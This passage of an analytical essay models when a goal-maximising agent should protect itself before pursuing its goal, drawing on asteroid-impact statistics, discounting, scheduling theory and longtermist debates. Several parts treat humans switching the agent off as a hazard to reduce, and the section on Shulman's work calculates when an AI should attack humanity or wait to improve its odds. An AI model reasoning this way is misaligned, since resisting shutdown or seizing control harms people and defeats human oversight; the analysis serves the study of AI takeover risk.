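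The discount rate can still determine whether sending a probe is worthwhile. If a probe takes 50 years to bring in anything useful, an agent that discounts at 5% a year values those gains at only 8% of what they would be worth at launch. Bostrom's argument shows that if sending such a probe is worthwhile now, an equally good opportunity will be worthwhile in 100 million years, but it does not show that either is worthwhile. The argument also requires the agent to spend the resources and receive the benefit at close to the same time. If the agent builds a telescope today to guard against an impact in the year 200,000, it counts the resources it spends at full value and the benefit at almost nothing.

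The agent that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist in a million years has a deadline but no spare time. It could use every year to make more, so any protective step reduces its output. If it makes a constant number of paperclips a year, spending 30 years to halve the one-in-a-million hazard reduces the final stock by 0.003% and raises the chance that the stock survives from 37% to 61%. Protection would be worthwhile even if it left the machines idle for up to 297,000 years. The discount rate has no effect here either, because all the paperclips are counted on the same day.

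### Doing both at once

In all these calculations the agent stops work on its goal while it protects itself, but often it would not have to. If some machines can build telescopes to watch for threats and others can only bend wire for the goal, leaving the wire-bending machines idle adds no protection. The agent should then run both groups from the first day, so protection would not come first, however valuable it may be.

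The order matters when protection and production compete for the same resources. Suppose every machine can do either job, and a protective step that takes ten years with all the machines would take twenty with half of them. With no discounting and a hazard that falls from 1% to 0.1% a year once the step is complete, putting all the machines on protection first gives an expected 905 years' worth of output. Splitting them equally gives 828, because the high hazard lasts ten years longer. When machines are this interchangeable, the best choice at any moment is to assign either all of them or none of them to protection. If separate machines could do the protecting, production would not have to pause, and the agent would get about 914 years' worth.

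Diminishing returns also favour a mixture. Adding a second telescope may nearly double the rate at which the agent finds meteorites, but a hundredth may mostly look at sky that the others already cover. Once enough machines are working on protection, another would contribute more to the goal by making paperclips. The agent would then divide its machines so that moving one from either job to the other would not help, which is Omohundro's rule for allocating resources.

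Some protective measures, such as launching Bostrom's self-copying probes, also take very little effort to start. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), a paper about why astronomers see no signs of alien civilisations, suggests that a civilisation of computers might keep most of its activity in efficient places near home while sending easily built probes, archives and "seed systems" to nearby stars. An agent that could do this might launch the probes in its first week, but describing it as postponing its goal would be misleading.

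### Growing first

An agent may also leave its goal until very late when it faces no threats at all. Suppose it has machines that can either build more machines or make paperclips, and it wants the largest possible total by date D. If all the machines build machines, their number grows at a rate g, so after s years there are e^(gs) times as many. If the agent then switches them all to paperclips, its total output is proportional to:

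e^(gs) · (D − s)

Waiting another year to switch gives the agent more machines but less time to use them. The two effects balance when g(D − s) = 1, so production should start at D − 1/g. At 10% growth, an agent with 1,000 years available should spend 990 of them building machines and make paperclips only in the last 10. At 2% growth, it would make them in the last 50. A later deadline would delay the start of production by the same amount, leaving its length at 1/g years.

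Biologists know this result from annual plants, which put their energy into leaves or seeds and die at the end of the season. *Is timing of reproduction according to temperature sums an optimal strategy?* (Johansson and Bolmgren, 2019) describes a model in which the best plan is to switch once, from growing only leaves to growing only seeds. The switch comes when the growth rate, added up over the rest of the season, equals 1. A gram of leaf grown before that date will produce more than a gram of seed by the end of the season, and a gram grown after it will produce less. If the growth rate is constant, this date is again D − 1/g.

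The switch is sudden because the model assumes a fixed rate of exchange between leaves and seeds. *Quantifying and understanding reproductive allocation schedules in plants* traces this work back to Cole and reports that models with only such a linear trade-off always favour growing first and then reproducing in one "big bang". According to *Twelve fundamental life histories evolving through allocation‐dependent fecundity and survival*, the share of energy going to seeds should rise gradually if seeds bring diminishing returns. A paperclip agent with a shortage of wire would likewise have reason to start a small production line early.

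Uncertainty about conditions has a similar effect. Iwasa (2023), in *Mathematical modeling for developmental processes*, describes a plant whose light switches unpredictably between good and bad. While small, it should grow in either kind of light. Past a critical size it should grow only when the light is good, and late in the season it should stop growing. Johansson and Bolmgren also cite a model by King and Roughgarden in which the length of the season varies and the plant cannot adjust its schedule to each year's season. It may do best to grow and reproduce at the same time, since a plant that waits for a late switch could die in a short season before producing any seeds. An agent that doesn't know its due date has the same reason to produce something early.

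A threat that destroys everything at once does not change the date of the switch, because it reduces the expected output of every schedule by the same factor. Johansson and Bolmgren report that a plant's best flowering date similarly stays the same if it loses leaves and seeds at equal rates. A threat to the machines alone changes the date only slightly. If disasters strike the machines at 1% a year but spare finished paperclips, an agent with 10% growth should start production about 10.5 years before the deadline instead of 10.

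Growth at a constant rate cannot last for 990 years, though. At 10% a year, a single kilogram of machinery would reach about 10⁴³ kilograms, the mass Sandberg and colleagues use for a supercluster of galaxies. The machinery would match the Earth's mass after about 570 years. From then on, distance would limit growth, and the agent would have little reason to wait. A few probes at the edge of the colonised region can carry on the expansion while machines in the middle make paperclips.

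Sandberg and colleagues proposed another reason for late production. Erasing a bit of information takes energy in proportion to the temperature, and the universe is cooling. They calculated that a civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible could do up to 10³⁰ times as much computation by expanding early, storing its resources and waiting about a trillion years. They called this wait aestivation, which means sleeping through a hot summer.

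Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, replied that the calculation assumes the civilisation must release its waste heat into the cold background of space. It could instead transfer the disorder from its computing to matter and radiation it controls, at any time and without giving up a later bonus. They concluded that waiting is worthwhile only once the civilisation has taken control of all accessible matter and fully exploited it, and that the same holds for projects that move matter around, such as galaxy-scale art. Their model is simplified, but the reply removes the main reason for idleness and strengthens the case for early expansion, because the cooling of space makes even inert matter worth seizing.

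### Expanding first or protecting first

A paperclip agent that produces nothing for centuries may therefore be growing, and its idle production lines are not evidence that it is worried about meteorites. Growth also competes with protection. If the machines stop multiplying for τ years while they build defences, the final output falls by a factor of e^(−gτ). For an agent with a due date D, protection at the very start is then better than none only if:

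τ < (h−h′)D/(g+h−h′)

With 1,000 years to go, 10% annual growth and an annual hazard that protection cuts from 1% to 0.1%, the longest delay worth accepting for protection is 83 years. If protection instead halves a one-in-a-million hazard, the limit is less than two days. The growth rate limits the worthwhile delay as a discount rate does for other goals, even though this agent may not discount at all.

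Even a step within these limits may be better later, because growth makes it quicker. Suppose the defences would take the original machines ten years. After a century of 10% growth there are 22,000 times as many machines, and the same job takes four hours, provided that they can share it out. The best moment comes when the step would take no longer than:

(h−h′) / [g(g+h−h′)]

For the hazard that falls from 1% to 0.1%, this is about ten months. The agent should grow for 25 years, until the ten-year job takes ten months, and then build its defences. For the meteorite, it should grow for about 122 years, until the job takes less than half an hour. Its chance of being hit in the meantime is about one in 8,000. In both cases the agent should grow first, then protect itself, then make paperclips, so protection still comes before the goal, provided that building machines doesn't count as work on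 the goal.

Economists have a different argument for leaving safety until later. Hall and Jones, as summarised by Bostrom, point out that as societies get richer, extra consumption adds less to people's lives while extra years stay valuable, so a larger share of income goes to staying alive. This reason for delay does not apply to a paperclip maximiser, because it values its billionth paperclip as much as its first. It waits only because defences will soon take it less time to build.

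The case for protection first grows stronger again once distance limits growth. If an agent's territory expands at a constant speed in all directions, its volume grows roughly as the cube of time, though Bostrom notes that the agent would gain resources in spurts as its probes reached new planets and galaxies. Over a million years, pausing for a decade reduces the final volume by about 0.003%, whereas halving a one-in-a-million annual hazard raises the chance of keeping that volume by about 65%. Sandberg and colleagues add that civilisations which start early can occupy space before their rivals do. An agent with competitors could therefore lose far more than 0.003% by pausing for a decade, and would have reason to send out its probes before building anything to protect their place of origin.

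## Ranking the threats, and where meteorites come

Most of the examples so far have assumed a one-in-a-million chance each year that a meteorite destroys the agent and everything it cares about. Whether that figure is realistic depends on how big the meteorite would have to be. A meteorite that flattens a factory may leave a second factory on another continent untouched, but one several kilometres across could endanger both.

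### How often asteroids hit the Earth

Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, estimated how often Earth is hit by near-Earth objects (asteroids and comets whose orbits come close to Earth's) at least 140 metres across. They simulated five million objects with realistic orbits for 150 years and found three hits, which scales to about 9 impacts per 100,000 years for an estimated real population of 22,800. The sample is very small, and one more or one fewer hit would have changed the result to 12 or 6. They list two other recent estimates, both 4 per 100,000 years. *NEOMOD 2* (2023), a model of the near-Earth population based on telescope surveys, gives a chance of about 4.5% for such an impact in this millennium.

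Larger objects hit much less often. The Planetary Society's *Will an asteroid hit Earth* reports that objects like the one that exploded over Tunguska in Siberia in 1908 arrive once or twice a millennium. *The steady state population of Earth's minimoons of lunar provenance* (2025) gives a rate of 1.54 per million years for objects of 1 km or more. In *Dark Primitive Asteroids Account for a Large Share of K/Pg-Scale Impacts*, Nesvorný, Bottke and Marchi (2021) expect 16 to 32 asteroids over 5 km, and 2 to 4 over 10 km, to hit in a billion years.

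| Size of object | Average time between impacts | Chance per year, anywhere on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Over about 9 m | 17 to 29 years | 3.4% to 6% |
| Tunguska size | 500 to 1,000 years | 0.1% to 0.2% |
| Over 140 m | 11,000 to 25,000 years | 4 to 9 in 100,000 |
| Over 1 km | 650,000 years | 1.5 in a million |
| Over 5 km | 31 to 63 million years | 1.6 to 3.2 in 100 million |
| Over 10 km | 250 to 500 million years | 2 to 4 in a billion |

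A single factory is a very small target. According to *Paradoxes of planetary defence* in the London Review of Books, the Tunguska explosion flattened 2,000 square kilometres of forest, or about one part in 255,000 of the Earth's surface. If such an explosion happens once or twice in a thousand years, the chance that it flattens a particular factory is between 1 in 260 million and 1 in 130 million a year. That is slightly higher than the chance of an object over 10 km across landing anywhere on Earth. The agent can deal with the local threat by building a second factory far away, without a telescope or a spacecraft.

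A second factory may not help against an object that affects the whole planet, and nobody knows exactly how large such an object has to be. Nugent and colleagues describe models in which a large impact causes fires on several continents and raises enough dust to stop photosynthesis. Humans would starve, but a machine with a nuclear power supply might keep running in the dark. If any object over 1 km would destroy the agent, the hazard is 1.5 in a million a year, close to the figure in the earlier examples. If it would take an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs, the hazard is at least a hundred times lower. Physics Today's *The threat from cosmic flotsam* puts the yearly chance of a repeat at about 1 in 100 million, which lies between Nesvorný's rates for objects over 5 km and over 10 km. That is a reasonable round number for a sturdy agent.

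### What people can do about asteroids in 2026

In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one, Didymos. The collision changed Dimorphos's speed by 2.6 millimetres a second and shortened its twelve-hour orbit by 33 minutes. O'Neill (2026) reports in *NASA’s DART mission changed orbit of asteroid Didymos around sun* that the collision also shortened the pair's 770-day orbit around the sun by 0.15 seconds. Debris flying off the surface roughly doubled the push from the spacecraft alone.

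Such a push has to come early. A change in speed also changes how long each orbit takes, so an asteroid on a nearly circular orbit drifts about three times as far as the change in speed alone would carry it. If its speed changed by 2.6 millimetres a second, a lone asteroid would take about 26 years to drift by one Earth radius. This fits the estimate from Nugent and colleagues that a similar mission would need years to decades of notice.

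DART's method also works only on asteroids up to roughly 300 metres in size, or smaller ones if the warning comes late, according to an article in SpaceNews. A 10 km asteroid has about 300,000 times the volume of Dimorphos, so the same impact would have changed the larger asteroid's speed by a few billionths of a metre per second. The test therefore shows that people could prevent some regional disasters, but it is very weak evidence that anyone could stop an asteroid big enough to threaten every factory on Earth.

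The effect of hitting an asteroid also depends on what it is made of. The European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft reached Dimorphos in late 2026. *First Images Reveal Results of NASA's Asteroid-Smashing Mission* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a crater the size of a sports stadium, hundreds of boulders in orbit and an asteroid that now tumbles wildly. Scientists had disagreed about whether NASA's impact would leave a crater at all. Hera should help them predict how other asteroids would respond to being hit.

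Finding the asteroids is the slower part. A US law required NASA to find 90% of the objects over 140 metres by 2020. The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that a NASA official estimated there are about 25,000 of them, of which the agency has located about 40%. According to the same article, no system is ready to deflect any of them. NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope, should find many of the dark ones and those hidden in the sun's glare. NASA (2026) announced on 26 October that the telescope's sunshade was ready, and JPL's *NASA’s Next-Gen Near-Earth Asteroid Space Telescope Takes Shape* (2026) gives an earliest launch date of September 2027. *Startvorbereitung von NEO Surveyor* estimates its cost at $1.2 billion. DART cost $330 million and Hera €360 million, according to Physics World's *European Space Agency launches Hera mission to investigate asteroid ‘crash-scene’*.

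A telescope would do almost nothing to lower an agent's risk from asteroids unless the agent could deflect them or move out of their way. Physics Today compares a survey to looking both ways before crossing the street, which helps only because the pedestrian can then wait. If the agent can do either, a telescope lets it put off the part that takes the most resources. With decades of warning, it could keep watch with a few machines and build a deflector only when it finds something on a collision course, which for objects over 140 metres should happen about once in 11,000 to 25,000 years. Comets from the outer solar system can arrive with much less warning, so an agent worried about them would have to build its deflector in advance.

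### The meteorite calculation with real figures

Suppose that a defence would cut the hazard tenfold, that the goal yields value every year, and that meteorites are the only threat. The condition from the previous section then gives the longest delay worth accepting. In the first column of results, only an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs could destroy the agent, and in the second, any object over 1 km across would destroy it.

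| Discount rate δ | Hazard of 1 in 100 million a year | Hazard of 1.54 in a million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 230 million years | 1.5 million years |
| 0.0001% a year | 8,900 years | 311,000 years |
| 0.01% a year | 11 months | 135 years |
| 1% a year | 47 minutes | 5 days |

The answer for the sturdy agent ranges from less than an hour to over 200 million years. A ten-year defence project is worthwhile only if the sturdy agent's discount rate is below about 0.003% a year, or the fragile agent's is no more than about 0.04%. Using 3 in a billion for the sturdy agent, the middle of Nesvorný's range for objects over 10 km, would lengthen the upper figure to about 770 million years and shorten the lower one to 14 minutes.

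These delays assume that the whole agent stops work, so we can also convert them into budgets. Forty-seven minutes is about 0.009% of a year, so an agent with a 1% discount rate and a factory that produces $10 million of goods a year should spend at most about $900 on the defence. If the agent ran the entire world economy, at roughly $100 trillion a year, the limit would be about $9 billion. That would pay for several space telescopes, though perhaps not for a way to move a 10 km asteroid. Large agents can afford meteorite defence much more easily than small ones, because it costs about the same whatever it protects.

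### Which threat to deal with first

Real agents face more than one threat. Suppose an agent has to survive to a distant date and can take two protective steps, A and B, one after the other. Its total hazard is H. Step A takes τ_A years and lowers the hazard by r_A, and step B takes τ_B years and lowers it by r_B. Both orders leave the agent equally safe at the end, so the only difference is the risk it runs on the way. If A comes first, the accumulated hazard is:

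Hτ_A + (H − r_A)τ_B

If B comes first, it is:

Hτ_B + (H − r_B)τ_A

The chance of surviving both steps is e raised to minus this total, so the smaller total is better. Subtracting one from the other shows that A should come first if:

r_A/τ_A > r_B/τ_B

The agent should therefore begin with whichever step lowers the hazard most per year of work. With more than two steps, it can keep swapping adjacent steps that are in the wrong order until the list is sorted. This ordering follows Smith's rule from scheduling theory, which a workshop can use to order its jobs when each unfinished job costs money for every day it waits. Discounting doesn't change the order, because the steps take the same total time whichever comes first.

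The next table applies the rule to an agent in a single factory. It uses the sturdy agent's meteorite hazard, and the other figures are invented for illustration. The last column gives the longest delay worth accepting for each step once the agent has completed the steps above it, if the goal produces value every year and the agent doesn't discount future value.

| Threat | Yearly hazard, before and after | Time needed | Fall in yearly hazard per year of work | Longest delay worth accepting |
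|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment failure | 5%, then 0.5% | 6 months | 9 percentage points | 10 years |
| Fire | 1%, then 0.1% | 3 months | 3.6 points | 8 years |
| People switching it off | 2%, then 1% | 2 years | 0.5 points | 17 years |
| Flood | 0.1%, then 0.01% | 1 year | 0.09 points | 3.2 years |
| Meteorites | 1 in 100 million, then 1 in a billion | 10 years | 0.00000009 points | 18 minutes |

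The agent should start with spare parts. Fire comes second, even though people are the bigger threat, because sprinklers take only three months to install. Meteorites come last. A year spent on flood defences lowers the hazard a million times as much as a year spent on meteorite defences, so the meteorite project would have to take about five minutes instead of ten years to rank ahead of floods.

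If the agent began with meteorites, it would spend ten years exposed to worn bearings and electrical fires, and its chance of completing all five steps would be 39%. Leaving meteorites until last would raise that to 75%. Skipping them would give it an 89% chance of completing the other four steps. It could then start on its goal more than six years sooner than if it had completed only the meteorite project.

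The best plan here is to skip meteorite defence. After the first four steps, a hazard of about 1.6% a year remains, mostly from people and equipment, so the agent will probably be gone within a century or so, long before an asteroid is likely to arrive. The remaining threats act like a discount rate, cutting the delay worth accepting for meteorite defence from 230 million years to 18 minutes. To justify ten years of work on meteorites, the agent would first have to reduce its other hazards to a combined total below about 0.003% a year, or 1 in 33,000. An agent with a due date and plenty of spare time loses nothing by spending those ten years, so it would defend against meteorites too, after dealing with every other threat.

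An impatient agent stops working on threats sooner. At a discount rate of 5%, the agent in the table should deal with equipment failure and fire and then start on its goal, because the work on the third threat takes two years and justifies a delay of only about 22 months.

However, judging each step on its own can be a mistake. Suppose an agent that doesn't discount faces two threats of 1% a year, and that cutting either one to 0.1% takes 40 years during which it produces nothing. With no protection, it can expect 50 years of output. Reducing only one threat lowers that to 41 years, but reducing both raises it to 145. The first reduction is worthwhile because it gives the agent a good chance of surviving long enough to benefit from the second. An agent that hardly discounts may therefore work through a long list of threats even if reducing any one of them alone would not be worthwhile.

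Meteorites move up the list once the agent has copies of itself and its target in many places. A fire, a flood or a Tunguska-sized explosion then destroys only one site, which the others can replace. The main remaining threats are those that can reach every site at once, such as a design fault shared by all the copies, a war, or an asteroid several kilometres wide. Even then, meteorites would come first only if the agent had already dealt with the others or could do nothing about them. Known dates can also change the order. If a telescope finds an asteroid due to hit in 40 years, the hazard is no longer a tiny constant risk, and deflecting that asteroid may become the agent's most urgent job.

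### Protective steps that create new threats

The ranking assumes that each step only makes the agent safer. The astronomers Sagan and Ostro (1994) argued in *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions* that asteroids are a real danger but the technology to divert them is a greater one. Anyone who can push an asteroid off a collision course can also use that ability to cause a collision. As the London Review of Books describes their argument, learning to deflect asteroids could therefore make an impact more likely.

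Cutting the hazard from 1 in 100 million a year to 1 in a billion removes 9 chances in a billion a year. If the deflector adds more risk than that through misuse or accident, it makes the agent less safe, and no amount of patience can justify building it. The margin is wider for objects over 140 metres. A perfect defence against them would remove 4 to 9 chances in 100,000 a year, so it would do more good than harm as long as people misused it less often than about once every 11,000 to 25,000 years. It is hard to see how anyone could be confident that misuse would stay below either limit, given that nobody has had the technology for more than a few years.

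Founders Pledge, which advises donors, takes the other side in *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*. There are good reasons to doubt that an asteroid would appeal to an attacker. It could take decades to arrive, giving other countries' telescopes time to spot it, and its path would be hard to control precisely enough to spare the attacker. A state that wants to destroy a city already has missiles that can do it in half an hour. These reasons apply more to deliberate use by a state than to accidents or to a group that wants to destroy everyone.

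The risk also depends on the type of deflector. A spacecraft like DART pushes so weakly that it could make an asteroid hit Earth only if the asteroid was already going to pass very close. Nuclear explosives could move larger objects at shorter notice, which makes them more useful and more dangerous. The SpaceNews article notes that objects over 300 metres arrive about once in 100,000 years, and asks whether keeping nuclear devices ready for that long would be riskier than the impact. Scientific American's *NASA's Flimsy Argument for Nuclear Weapons* maintains that defence against asteroids won't need them. Telescopes carry much less of this risk, which is another reason to build them first and wait to build a deflector until an object needs deflecting.

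A protective step can also remove a defence that the agent didn't know it had. Skeptic recounts Sagan's story of Camarina, a Greek city in Sicily, whose people drained a marsh to improve public health. The marsh had kept out their enemies, who then marched in and destroyed the city. Before the agent ranks a step, it should subtract any risk the step adds from the risk it expects the step to remove.

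Sagan and Ostro were thinking of a world of rival states. If an optimiser controlled every spacecraft, nobody else could misuse its deflector, though it could still make mistakes itself. People sharing the planet with an optimiser might reasonably be alarmed if it were learning to steer asteroids. If the project added 9 in a billion to the yearly chance of their switching the optimiser off, the whole benefit would be gone.

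### When attacking people is a poor form of protection

In the table, people switching the agent off is a threat like fire or flood. But people can respond to what the agent does, and attacking them may be far more dangerous than leaving them alone. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, examined this choice for AI systems that might be able to defeat humanity but couldn't be confident of it, and argued that Omohundro's drives are less threatening in such cases than they are for very powerful systems. A weaker AI is less likely to win, so it also has less motive to try.

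The choice depends on how much the AI expects to get from cooperation, from a successful attack and from a failed one. Call these values C, S and F. Attacking is better only if the chance of success is greater than:

(C − F)/(S − F)

If winning is worth 100 to the AI, losing is worth 0 and cooperation is worth 60, conflict is the better choice only if the AI has a better than 60% chance of winning. Shulman suggested two ways to make conflict less attractive if nobody can build reliably safe AI. Designers could build systems whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy, and people could credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning. Raising the value of cooperation to 95 would raise the required chance of winning to above 95%.

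This works well for an AI that wants 32 paperclips, but much less well for one that wants as many as possible. If people let a paperclip maximiser use 1% of the resources it could seize, and a failed attack would leave it with nothing, any chance of success above 1% makes attacking the better choice. Shulman's first proposal is therefore about what goals to give an AI, and it helps little with an AI that already has an unlimited goal. The second proposal can still help, but only if people can offer such an AI a large share of the resources it could seize.

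Given the same goal and prospects, an AI that cares more about the distant future could also cooperate for longer before attacking. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of winning today and would have a 90% chance in ten years, with a 2% risk each year that people switch it off in the meantime. If it cares only about what happens after it wins and doesn't discount the future, it should wait, because waiting gives it a 74% chance overall. At an annual discount rate of 5%, waiting is worth only as much as a 45% chance today, so the AI should attack at once. The LessWrong commenter who expected agents with long-term goals to "first take control" may therefore have been wrong about the timing.

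## Whether the gain from protection lasts

In the formulas so far, a finished protective step lowers the hazard for good, but many real defences wear out. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán uses "persistence" to mean how long a measure keeps working. He contrasts a law that the next government repeals after five years with a shield in space that could protect Earth from asteroids for thousands of years.

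For an agent that doesn't discount, a goal with a steady yearly value u is worth u/h, so a permanent cut in the hazard from h to h′ multiplies its value by h/h′. A different step might remove the hazard completely, but only for d years. The agent is then certain to collect ud during those years, and afterwards it faces the old hazard with the same prospects as on its first day. The total is:

u(d + 1/h)

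So d years of perfect safety add only d years' worth of value. The table applies this to a factory with a hazard of 1% a year. The last column gives the longest time the factory should stand idle while the agent builds each defence, if the agent can build that defence only once.

| Protection | Expected output once it is in place | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 years' worth | – |
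| Hazard removed for 10 years | 110 | 9.5 years |
| Hazard removed for 100 years | 200 | 69 years |
| Hazard cut to 0.1% for 100 years | 186 | 62 years |
| Hazard cut to 0.1% for 1,000 years | 669 | 190 years |
| Hazard cut to 0.1% permanently | 1,000 | 230 years |

For a perfect but temporary defence, the limit in the last column is ln(1 + hd)/h, which is always less than d. An agent should therefore never spend longer building such a defence than it will last. Permanently halving a one-in-a-million meteorite hazard justifies a delay of up to 693,000 years, but halving it for 50 years justifies a delay of only up to 25 years.

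An agent that can rebuild its defences does much better, though it then alternates between protecting itself and pursuing its goal instead of only protecting itself first. If it stops work for one year in every 51 to renew a defence that halves the meteorite hazard, it can expect about 1.92 million years' worth of output, compared with one million if it never protects itself and two million if the defence never wears out.

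Muñoz Morán suspects that few measures have large effects for more than 50 years, partly because politics and technology change and partly because somebody else would often have taken the same step later. The second reason applies to an optimiser that shares a planet with people. If those people would build an equally good asteroid defence in 20 years anyway, the optimiser's defence adds only 20 years of protection.

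Protection needs to last only until the goal is achieved, so for the statue that takes 300 years to carve, a 300-year shield is as good as a permanent one. For the monument due in 1,000 years, which faces a hazard of 0.1% a year, a century of perfect safety raises the chance of success from 37% to 41%, whichever of the ten centuries is the safe one.

### Safety before speed

Philosophers have tested this reasoning most fully in a debate about human extinction, in which humanity takes the place of the agent. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates what humanity loses by delaying the settlement of space. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10¹³ stars. Bostrom assumed that computers powered by each star could perform 10⁴² operations a second and that simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷ operations a second. Humanity would then lose about 10²⁹ possible lives for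 each second of delay. If only biological humans count, with ten billion living around each star, the loss is still more than 10¹³ lives a second.

Despite these figures, Bostrom concluded that anyone who wants to maximise the total number of good lives should put safety before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people could realistically delay settlement by only years or decades. He calculated that reducing the risk of failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. This figure follows from a future of a billion years, 1% of which is 10 million years.

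The same arithmetic applies to an optimiser that makes paperclips. If it adds up its score over all of space and time, and hardly discounts, it should also accept delay in exchange for safety. Bostrom noted an exception for someone who cares mainly about people alive today, who has to balance safety against speed because those people may die of old age before the benefits arrive. An optimiser whose target grows old has the same problem. If its goal is to cure one particular patient, it can't spend a century on defences first, even with a discount rate of zero.

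Bostrom's figure also depends on humanity being fairly safe once it gets past the danger. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023) considers what happens if the danger continues. Its simplest model, taken from the philosopher Toby Ord, gives every century the same value and the same risk of extinction. At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries like the present one, and at 0.1% it is worth nearly a thousand. In either case, removing all the risk for one century adds one century's worth of value.

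In this model, taking one percentage point off a 20% risk this century is worth about five years, compared with 10 million in Bostrom's calculation. The difference comes from very different assumptions about the survivors' future. Even permanent reductions can be worth fairly little if they leave the risk high. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in every future century adds about 56 years, while cutting it by nine-tenths adds 4,500. Thorstad concludes that people who think extinction is likely have less reason than they suppose to give its prevention overwhelming priority.

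Survival is worth more if later centuries are better than early ones. *High risk, low reward* includes a case in which value grows as the cube of time, as it might for a civilisation spreading through space. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth for one century is then worth about 60 times the present century, compared with a tenth of the present century if value stays constant. But if the risk starts at 0.2%, the same proportional cut is worth 75 million times the present century, so a high continuing risk reduces the expected value of a growing civilisation even more than that of a static one.

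An optimiser that faces a high hazard and can't reduce it for long should therefore start making paperclips. But Thorstad's argument gives it no reason to skip a step that would greatly reduce the hazard forever, such as the permanent cut in the table. *High risk, low reward* accepts that a large enough permanent reduction could be arbitrarily valuable, but doubts that anyone today knows how to achieve one.

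The starting figure may also be too high. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, notes that even a constant risk could be well below 0.1% a year. It cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's view that an influential estimate by Nicholas Stern was at least ten times too high. Someone who finds both estimates equally credible should use a risk much closer to Ng's when valuing the future, for the same reason that an agent unsure of its hazard should give more weight to the safer possibility.

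### A dangerous period that ends

Thorstad thinks the best reply to his argument is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which Carl Sagan popularised. On this view, humanity has acquired the power to destroy itself before learning to control that power; the risk will stay high for a while, then fall to a very low level if humanity survives.

This can make temporary protection extremely valuable. Suppose the factory's hazard is 1% a year for the next century and then falls to 0.1% without the agent doing anything. A perfect shield for that century adds 669 years of expected output, compared with 100 if the hazard never falls. But if the dangerous period lasts 1,000 years, a perfect shield for the first century adds only about 100, because the agent will almost certainly be destroyed during the remaining 900 years.

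Thorstad illustrates this with two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The person at risk for a weekend should do a great deal to stay alive, while the person at risk for a year should enjoy the time left. In his model, if a 20% risk per century lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the 20% risk lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century.

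Muñoz Morán found a similar effect over much shorter times. In one of his examples, humanity has a 20% risk of extinction over the next hundred years and a 0.01% risk each year after that, in a universe that lasts 10,000 years. Halving the risk for the first five years is worth about 28.6 years of the present world, compared with about 2.5 years if the risk never fell. Adding a second dangerous period reduced the value of protection by only about a quarter under his default assumptions.

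It is much less clear whether the risk will fall. In *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, Ord argues that the dangerous period is unlikely to last more than a few centuries, since humanity will either reduce the risk to a sustainable level or destroy itself. This is a good reason to expect the period to be short, but not to expect that humanity will survive it.

Thorstad examines three reasons for thinking that existential risk will fall enough for the gain to last. Humanity might become wiser, but he finds little explanation of how this would reduce the risk enough. Richer societies might spend more on safety, but he objects that new technology causes most of the risk, that nations tend to leave the spending to one another, and that some safety technologies, such as asteroid deflection, are themselves dangerous. Settling other planets would protect against natural disasters, but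 a colony on Mars might not be much protection against a hostile AI. Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at only one in 10,000, compared with a total risk of one in six.

Some of these objections would not apply to an optimiser. It has no voters to persuade and, if it has no rivals, nobody else to leave the spending to. Dangerous technology would still be a problem, as would any threat that can follow the optimiser from planet to planet. *High risk, low reward* sets aside the possibility closest to the case of a powerful optimiser, which is that a single AI could end the dangerous period by taking control of civilisation.

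Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* sets out 18 premises that this AI-based version might need. They include that the AI deals with every other serious threat, keeps those threats under control indefinitely, retains its goals and meets no unforeseen fatal danger. If all 18 were necessary and independent, and each was 75% likely, the chance that they all hold would be 0.56%. The report offers this only as an illustration, since many of the premises are likely to be true or false together. For a paperclip maximiser, the premises about whether future people and animals will have good lives are unnecessary, but those about lasting control still apply.

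Protection may be justified even if it probably won't last. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) point out that a 50% chance of having no future only halves the expected number of future people, while a 1% chance of an enormous future can multiply it by a hundred. The same asymmetry applies to an optimiser that doesn't know whether its defences will last. Suppose it faces a hazard of 1% a year, and a project has a 1% chance of permanently cutting that hazard to one in a million a year and a 99% chance of achieving nothing. With no discounting, the project justifies a delay of up to 461 years, even though the optimiser has only a 1% chance of surviving that long. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the longest justified delay is six months.

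Many people would refuse to stake everything on such a small chance, and Rethink Priorities notes that some theories of decision-making support that refusal. An optimiser can't refuse if accepting gives a higher expected score, however small the chance.

### Improving what survives

Bostrom later proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which tells people acting for the general good to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. This includes extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by the research group Forethought, argues against the rule even for people who don't discount the future. Compared with doing nothing, an action's value is:

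(P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b)

Here P is the chance of avoiding catastrophe and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript x marks the action, and b marks doing nothing. The first part of the sum is the gain from making survival more likely, which is the only part that counts under Maxipok. The second part is the gain from improving the future if humanity survives.

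In the paper's main example, terrorists with advanced biological weapons pose a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but its authoritarian control would permanently make the future 5% less valuable. If a future without that government is worth 100, refusing the government gives an expected value of 99 and accepting it gives 95. Following Maxipok would mean accepting it, despite the lower expected value. A paperclip maximiser would make the same mistake if it removed a 1% risk with a defence that permanently used up 5% of its steel.

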